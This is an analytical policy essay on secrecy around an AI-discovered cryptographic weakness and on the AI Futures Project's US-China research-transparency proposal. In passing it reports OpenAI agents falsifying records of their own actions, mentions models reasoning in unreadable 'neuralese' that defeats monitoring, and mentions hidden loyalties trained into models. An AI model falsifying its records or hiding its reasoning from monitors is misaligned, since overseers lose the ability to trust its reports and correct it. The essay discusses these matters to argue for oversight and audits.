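### What outsiders can learn about a secret

A company or agency can disclose a good deal about a secret without giving away its content.

| Fact about the secret | What the public had by 8 December | Would it help an attacker? |
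|---|---|---|
| That it exists | Confirmation from both companies and from US and British officials | A little, by suggesting that a search is worthwhile |
| Who knows | A few of the organisations, but no full list | Names could become targets; numbers and types of organisation would help little |
| Who decided to keep it | The companies consulted the government; nobody named an official or office responsible | No |
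| What officials asked of whom | Public advice to replace old cryptography; a request to pause research, known only through leaks | Hardly |
| When someone will review the secrecy | Nothing | No |
| The content | Officially, only that the weaknesses are mathematical and do not affect the post-quantum standards; leaks pointed to elliptic curves | Yes, especially the method |

The public learned the most useful fact, that the weakness exists, early enough to start replacing old systems, but did not learn who had decided on the secrecy. If the decision turns out to be a mistake, the companies can say they followed the government's advice, and officials can say the companies chose what to publish.

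One reason to record who had the information is that they could have traded on it. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirming that "we were briefed on something". Anyone who knew in October of a flaw in elliptic curves could have sold cryptocurrency before the price fell. The government should therefore keep a list of everyone it or the companies told, so that financial regulators could compare it with trading records. European companies already have to keep such lists of people with inside information.

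The companies also withheld their "exact discovery timelines". Exact dates might reveal how quickly a model can find this kind of weakness, but they would also show how long the companies and the government waited before warning anyone. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so anything sent with weak cryptography during the delay may eventually become readable. If the leaked October date is right, the delay was between one and two months, and checking the result may have taken much of it. Publishing only the month of discovery would let outsiders judge the delay without revealing much about the models.

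The name of the affected algorithm was hard to keep secret because the official advice hinted at it. Within hours of the NSA's announcement, Valsorda compared the guidance with the agency's earlier recommendations and inferred, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He thought RSA, another widely used system, might still be acceptable for a while, but Prince told people to assume that both were affected. A foreign intelligence service could presumably make the same inference as Valsorda, but a hospital's IT manager probably could not. Once the guidance was out, withholding the name gave less protection and left the least expert defenders with conflicting advice.

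### The reported request to pause research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. According to VandeHei, the administration asked the labs to pause, but it was unclear whether all of them did.

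On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed the accounts of a pause request. The agency may have made no such request, or it may have made one and objected to how reporters described it. A narrow request about cryptography would not necessarily slow AI as a whole. In their joint statement, the companies defended their research and did not mention a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

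Goldwasser favours careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs, so stopping legitimate researchers may only let an adversary find it first. Her company sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. But if the Times is right, events support her, because a second lab found much the same flaw about a month after the first.

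Her argument is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. A spy can steal a finding from a lab's servers, so a lab with poor security may reasonably pause for a few weeks to improve it, even if others could eventually make the same discovery.

Cryptographers have kept a discovery of this kind secret before. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing the Data Encryption Standard knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it quiet after discussions with the NSA. The secret lasted more than 15 years, until academics rediscovered the attack around 1990. In the meantime, outsiders suspected the NSA of planting a weakness in the cipher's internal tables. The tables were in fact strong against the secret attack, but nobody who knew this could say so. Several labs now run models that can do advanced mathematics, so a similar secret would probably not last nearly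 as long.

### Deadlines and outside reviewers

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in software privately tells the software's maker and sets a date for publishing the flaw. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives makers 90 days to repair a flaw. Without a deadline, a maker could keep asking for more time.

Ninety days is too short a deadline for disclosing a weakness in mathematics that millions of systems use. Britain wants the highest-priority systems to move to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030, and it has not changed that date. Disclosure should still have deadlines, but longer ones. The government could disclose the existence of the weakness and the office responsible on the first day, the affected algorithms within three months, and the method on a fixed later date. To postpone a stage, officials would have to publish a reason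 and a new date.

Researchers disclosed a flaw in stages like this in 2017, after finding that chips made by Infineon generated weak RSA keys. They told the company in February, announced the flaw in mid-October with a tool for identifying affected keys, and published the full method about two weeks later. That flaw was easier to handle because one company had made the chips.

Meanwhile, cryptographers with security clearance who work for neither the labs nor the NSA could examine the secret and report publicly whether the weakness is real, how serious it is and whether withholding the algorithm's name still protects anyone. An outside view is useful because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it can gain from a weakness that others leave in place. Its public call to replace the old cryptography is some evidence against that motive here. The main difficulty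 is finding reviewers. Many leading cryptographers are not American and could not easily get US clearance, and those who could might have to let the government vet their later papers.

If a lab had a complete attack, it could prove this without revealing the method. An outsider would create a new key and ask the lab to break it. This test would not work for a discovery that reduces the computation an attack needs but still leaves the attack impractical, which may be the case here.

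### Committing to a document without revealing it

A cryptographic commitment lets a company prove later what it wrote today. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and no one knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3.

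Anthropic could have used a commitment as follows:

1. On 5 December, it writes a file that describes the weakness, when it found it, who decided to withhold it and why. It adds a long random number to the file.
2. It publishes the file's hash, which reveals nothing about the contents.
3. In 2028, it publishes the file. Anyone can compute the hash and compare it with the one from 2026. If they match, Anthropic has not changed a single character.

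The random number prevents an attacker from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only the name of one of ten algorithms, an attacker could hash all ten names and see which one matched. With a 256-bit random number also in the file, the attacker would have to try about 10⁷⁷ numbers for each name.

The reasons in the file matter as much as the mathematics. If an official later claimed to have withheld the finding to protect hospitals, outsiders could check whether that was the reason recorded at the time.

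A matching hash proves only that the file existed by the day the company published the hash. The file could still be false or leave out an embarrassing fact, and the hash doesn't show that the secrecy was justified. A company could also commit to two files, one calling the weakness serious and the other calling it trivial, and later reveal whichever looked better. A public register with one numbered hash for each finding would make this harder. A hash also can't force anyone to reveal the file, so the company should give a sealed copy to a court or an audit office with a release date.

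### A test for justified secrecy

One good reason for secrecy can make weaker ones more believable. An agency could now cite encryption when asked why it delayed a model, and a lab could do the same to avoid publishing an embarrassing test result. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it, and a flaw in elliptic curves does not explain that secrecy. He still considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. Hinchcliffe (2026) is more worried and warns in *The New Crypto Wars* against a "permanent monopoly over discovery".

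To prevent this, a law could require anyone who withholds information on security grounds to meet four conditions for each fact:

1. **A specific harm.** They must state what someone could do with this fact that they could not do without it. Embarrassment does not count.
2. **No more than necessary.** They must publish everything else about the subject.
3. **An independent check.** Someone who has seen the whole secret, and does not benefit from keeping it, must agree.
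4. **An end date.** The fact becomes public on that date unless the independent checker approves an extension and publishes the reason.

The method of attack easily meets the first condition. The name of the algorithm probably met it until the NSA published its guidance, but the case that it still does is much weaker. A request to pause research does not meet it, because nobody can break a key by learning that an agency asked a lab to stop work. Officials might answer that such a request reveals how worried they are, but the NSA had already revealed that by telling operators to replace their cryptography immediately. As far as the public knows, none of the secrecy has met the third or fourth condition.

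Companies and agencies should also publish how many findings they are withholding and how long they have withheld each one. If the number rose from two to 200 in a year, legislators would have reason to ask whether all 200 were as dangerous as a flaw in the internet's cryptography.

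## A proposal for total research transparency

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed that the United States and China open nearly all frontier AI research to each other and to the public. The two governments would then negotiate which kinds of research to ban. The proposal, called Plan A, is written as a year-by-year scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than within a few years. California and the European Union require companies to report on their models, but under Plan A outsiders could examine the research itself.

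The group puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to a summary of Kokotajlo's interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

### Who would see what

Plan A divides data centres into two kinds. Inference data centres run finished models for customers, whose conversations would mostly stay private. Research data centres train new models and run experiments. Companies would still own the research centres, but American and Chinese auditors would make sure that they log everything they do there. The group's *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026) sorts the information into three databases:

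- **Opaque:** model weights, some training data and some technical settings. Nobody can read these directly, including the company's own researchers.
- **Internal:** everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. People outside the data centre can request any of it.
- **Public:** everything that goes in or out, including the answers to those requests.

The plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte per second to make model weights hard to steal. People would bid for a share of this connection, but everyone could read whatever the winners took out. At that speed, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, would take about 12 days to copy. A thief would also have to outbid everyone else and disguise the weights in files that anyone could inspect. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan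 A* (2026) that copying the weights would take decades. Copying would take that long only if the limit were much tighter or the models were hundreds of times larger.

Members of the public could also buy computing time in the research centres and run experiments on a half-trained model, with the same access as the company's researchers.

### How the two countries would find secret projects

A secret project needs chips, and few companies can design or make the best ones. Alexander explains that both governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers and post inspectors in the factories. They would trace existing chips through sales records. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, since one can use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, which they would then move to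 sites open to the other side's auditors.

Either country might hide the remaining 1.5 percent of the chips. Alexander reports the group's calculation that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a defence of the plan by one of its co-authors, however, puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal, or being on course to do so, at around 20 percent. That is high for an agreement meant to work without trust. These estimates are also rough, since *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

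### Regulators need to see the research

The case for Plan A rests on three premises: regulators cannot write good rules without seeing the research, rivals will not slow down unless they can check on one another, and countries can start with partial transparency and expand it later.

Suppose a lab develops a model design that learns faster but may be harder to control. Officials deciding whether to allow it need technical advice, but the people who know the design best work for the company that wants to use it. Officials could consult rival companies, which would readily point out a competitor's recklessness but might also oppose any rule that applied to the whole industry. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that academics, courts and independent researchers can check the advice.

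Ajeya Cotra of METR had just helped run the multi-company study behind METR's Frontier Risk Report, which had to work with limited transparency. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) reports that her team had to plan its argument before it saw the evidence. Each question to the companies needed an obvious connection to misalignment, so METR could not just ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the material, and when colleagues joined in, they raised many new considerations.

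A friend compared the process to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Cotra adds in a footnote to *Total research transparency would be nice* that the METR employee who tested Anthropic's monitoring spent three weeks hiding his progress from his own manager.

Cotra thinks total transparency would let scientists follow up on things they had not known to ask about and discuss them with anyone. It would also make rules easier to enforce. Regulators could state a general principle without defining every exception, because experts at competing companies would notice when someone violated its spirit. And a company would find it much harder to train a secret loyalty into a model, such as a hidden tendency to favour its maker, before selling the model to a government.

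Under Plan A, outsiders could have read the logs that contained the warning signs of the Hugging Face attack, which began the day after Cotra published her post. But they would still have had to notice the problem and persuade someone to act.

She mainly doubts that governments would ever agree to the proposal. They would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She calls this "a very tall order" and expects a more limited system of outside audits, including embedded assessments. But she warns that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust. The heavy redactions in METR's November report on Anthropic support her warning.

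### Rivals need to check one another

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause training was that less careful competitors would continue. Plan A would let each company and country see whether the others had stopped. It would also reduce the reward for continuing, since competitors could copy any new method.

The transparency plan gives the example of "neuralese", a way for models to reason in numbers that people cannot read. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in ordinary language so that people can monitor them, but each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a rival does so first. All four companies in METR's study said they did not use it. Under Plan A, their rivals could check that claim, and a company that developed neuralese would lose the ability to monitor its models for an advantage that its rivals would soon share.

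Companies would still have some incentive to improve their models. A company could profit from a new method during the weeks before others adapted it, and one with more chips could make better use of the same method. *Five counterintuitive insights* accepts that some pressure would remain, because many researchers enjoy improving models and better models enlarge the market for everyone. Transparency would therefore have to accompany limits on research, as it does in Plan A.

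### Countries can start with a partial view

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which the first deal is crude. Countries declare their computing infrastructure and stop training new models for about six months in 2029, while inspectors check that chips only run existing models. Inspectors need to know where the chips are and roughly what they are doing, but they do not have to see any algorithms, so two governments that distrust each other could agree to the deal quickly.

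The freeze gives the two countries time to negotiate the lasting arrangement and install monitoring equipment. They then open the research centres and resume training under a shared ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate. Each country regulates its own companies but can see how the other regulates its own. Other countries join later, with a limited say, in exchange for access to the models and a share of the wealth.

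The governments could also stop at one of several intermediate arrangements. The table shows the transparency plan's estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak and the co-author's estimates of how much safety-relevant information would reach the wider world.

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Algorithmic progress leaked | Safety information available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% | 90% |
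| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on a closed site; others get redacted reports | 47% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who cannot leave or send messages out | 14% | 0% |

Filtered transparency leaks so much because researchers remember what they have learned. If the table's numbers are right, filtering reduces leaks by 20 percentage points, but the public would get less than half as much information. However, the group calls its leak estimates "very rough" and says it lacks security expertise, so the table is weak evidence for choosing full publication.

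Other proposals would keep more of the research secret. *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* argues that the United States and China could enforce detailed limits by placing human auditors throughout each other's labs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research under an agreement led by the same two countries. A ban needs less disclosure because there is less research to inspect, but it would rule out the safety research on new models that Plan A is intended to allow.

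### Objections and the authors' replies

**It would spread dangerous capabilities.** A terrorist group or a secret state project could use the published methods. The authors reply that the weights would stay protected and that the deal would slow the discovery of new algorithms. Progress would come mainly from adding chips, which inspectors can count and guard. The co-author attributes half of future progress to algorithms and data and half to the computation stored in the weights. If 67 percent of the first half and 10 percent of the second leaked, a secret project would get about 38 percent of the total. (The post labels the 67 percent as the share protected, but its total is correct only if that is the share leaked.)

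The proposal is weaker on what happens if the deal collapses, which it puts at about 50 percent likely within ten years. It would make newly built data centres easy to destroy, partly by placing them near the rival's territory, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. But nobody can destroy a published algorithm, so if a country regretted the agreement and stopped publishing, its rivals would still keep everything they had learned.

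**Total transparency would remove the reward for invention.** This is deliberate for research that makes models more capable, but companies would also have less reason to pay for safety research that competitors could use for free. The co-author suggests large public subsidies, or temporary patents that let the inventor of a safety technique deploy more capable models for a while. Governments might also owe companies compensation. According to the transparency plan, companies might also avoid testing for bad behaviour if they could not hide the results. Requiring tests and letting outsiders run their own would help.

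**The necessary verification technology may not exist.** Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology is one to two years away. Kokotajlo puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, with monitoring adding perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Neither estimate shows that the equipment would withstand a government determined to cheat. To prevent secret training, for example, inspectors might regularly wipe the chips' memory so that no half-trained model remained. In an early test, the engineering company Amodo Design took about 24 hours to wipe a single rack and prove that it had done so. Faster methods may be possible, but nobody has shown that the whole system works.

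Research transparency can reveal a problem without settling how governments should respond to it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, points to an episode in which a Chinese company nearly develops a model that keeps learning after release. American experts want to ban the technique, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until they agree. The critic argues that countries sign treaties largely to avoid settling disputes this way, and doubts that China would consider such an invasive deal necessary. A co-author of the scenario replied that even an unstructured negotiation, with the facts in public view, would improve on the present, and invited proposals for a better procedure. The comparison with today is fair, but governments would probably want a procedure in place before they made their data centres easy for a rival to destroy.

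**The two governments could keep inspecting each other's research but close the public database.** They need the inspections to enforce the deal, but they don't need public access. They might also extend their monitoring to customers. Plan A already requires companies to log high-risk uses and lets only models behind the frontier run without records. By the critic's figures, the computing power guaranteed to be free of records could eventually be as little as a millionth of the total.

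The author replied that Plan A would still work with much more private use, and that other plans would leave AI in fewer hands with less public oversight. That may be true, but a commenter asked why China would not prefer Plan A without the privacy. The plan has an elaborate penalty for a government that cheats the other, but none for governments that shut the public out together.

### What one country could do alone

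Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. In an August interview with Lawfare, he said he somewhat regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He thinks domestic rules may be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. He also expects that slowing American research would slow China's, since Chinese developers build largely on American progress. If so, the United States could set its own limits without waiting for mutual inspections.

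Publishing algorithms is the part that works worst in a single country, because foreign rivals would get the methods and owe nothing in return. A company that did it alone would help its domestic rivals as well. Several other parts do not depend on a foreign partner:

- **Complete research logs.** A law could require developers to record activity in their research clusters and let auditors search the records. The logging system would have to be out of the models' reach, since some of OpenAI's agents learned to falsify records of their own actions.
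- **Inspection by competitors.** Experts from one lab could examine another's safety tests under a confidentiality agreement. Competition law might limit what they could share, so Congress might need to create an exemption.
- **Outside experiments.** Independent researchers could buy time on internal models, under supervision and without access to the weights. This would help them find problems that no questionnaire covered.
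- **A limit on research computing.** Kokotajlo suggests that companies might have to devote 80 percent of their computing power to customers and only 20 percent to research. Auditors could check the split without learning any algorithms. California's SB 27 would set a similar limit.

The second and third could begin as voluntary agreements, but a company could then withdraw whenever the results became embarrassing.

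Preparing the international part now has some support. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination (IFP 2026). IFP, a think tank, recommends using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. This preparation would not commit either country to publishing anything.

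A domestic law would also have to cover the government's own research. If inspectors could enter every company's research cluster but not a classified government one, officials could move the most sensitive work there, where neither the public nor the companies' rivals could see it.
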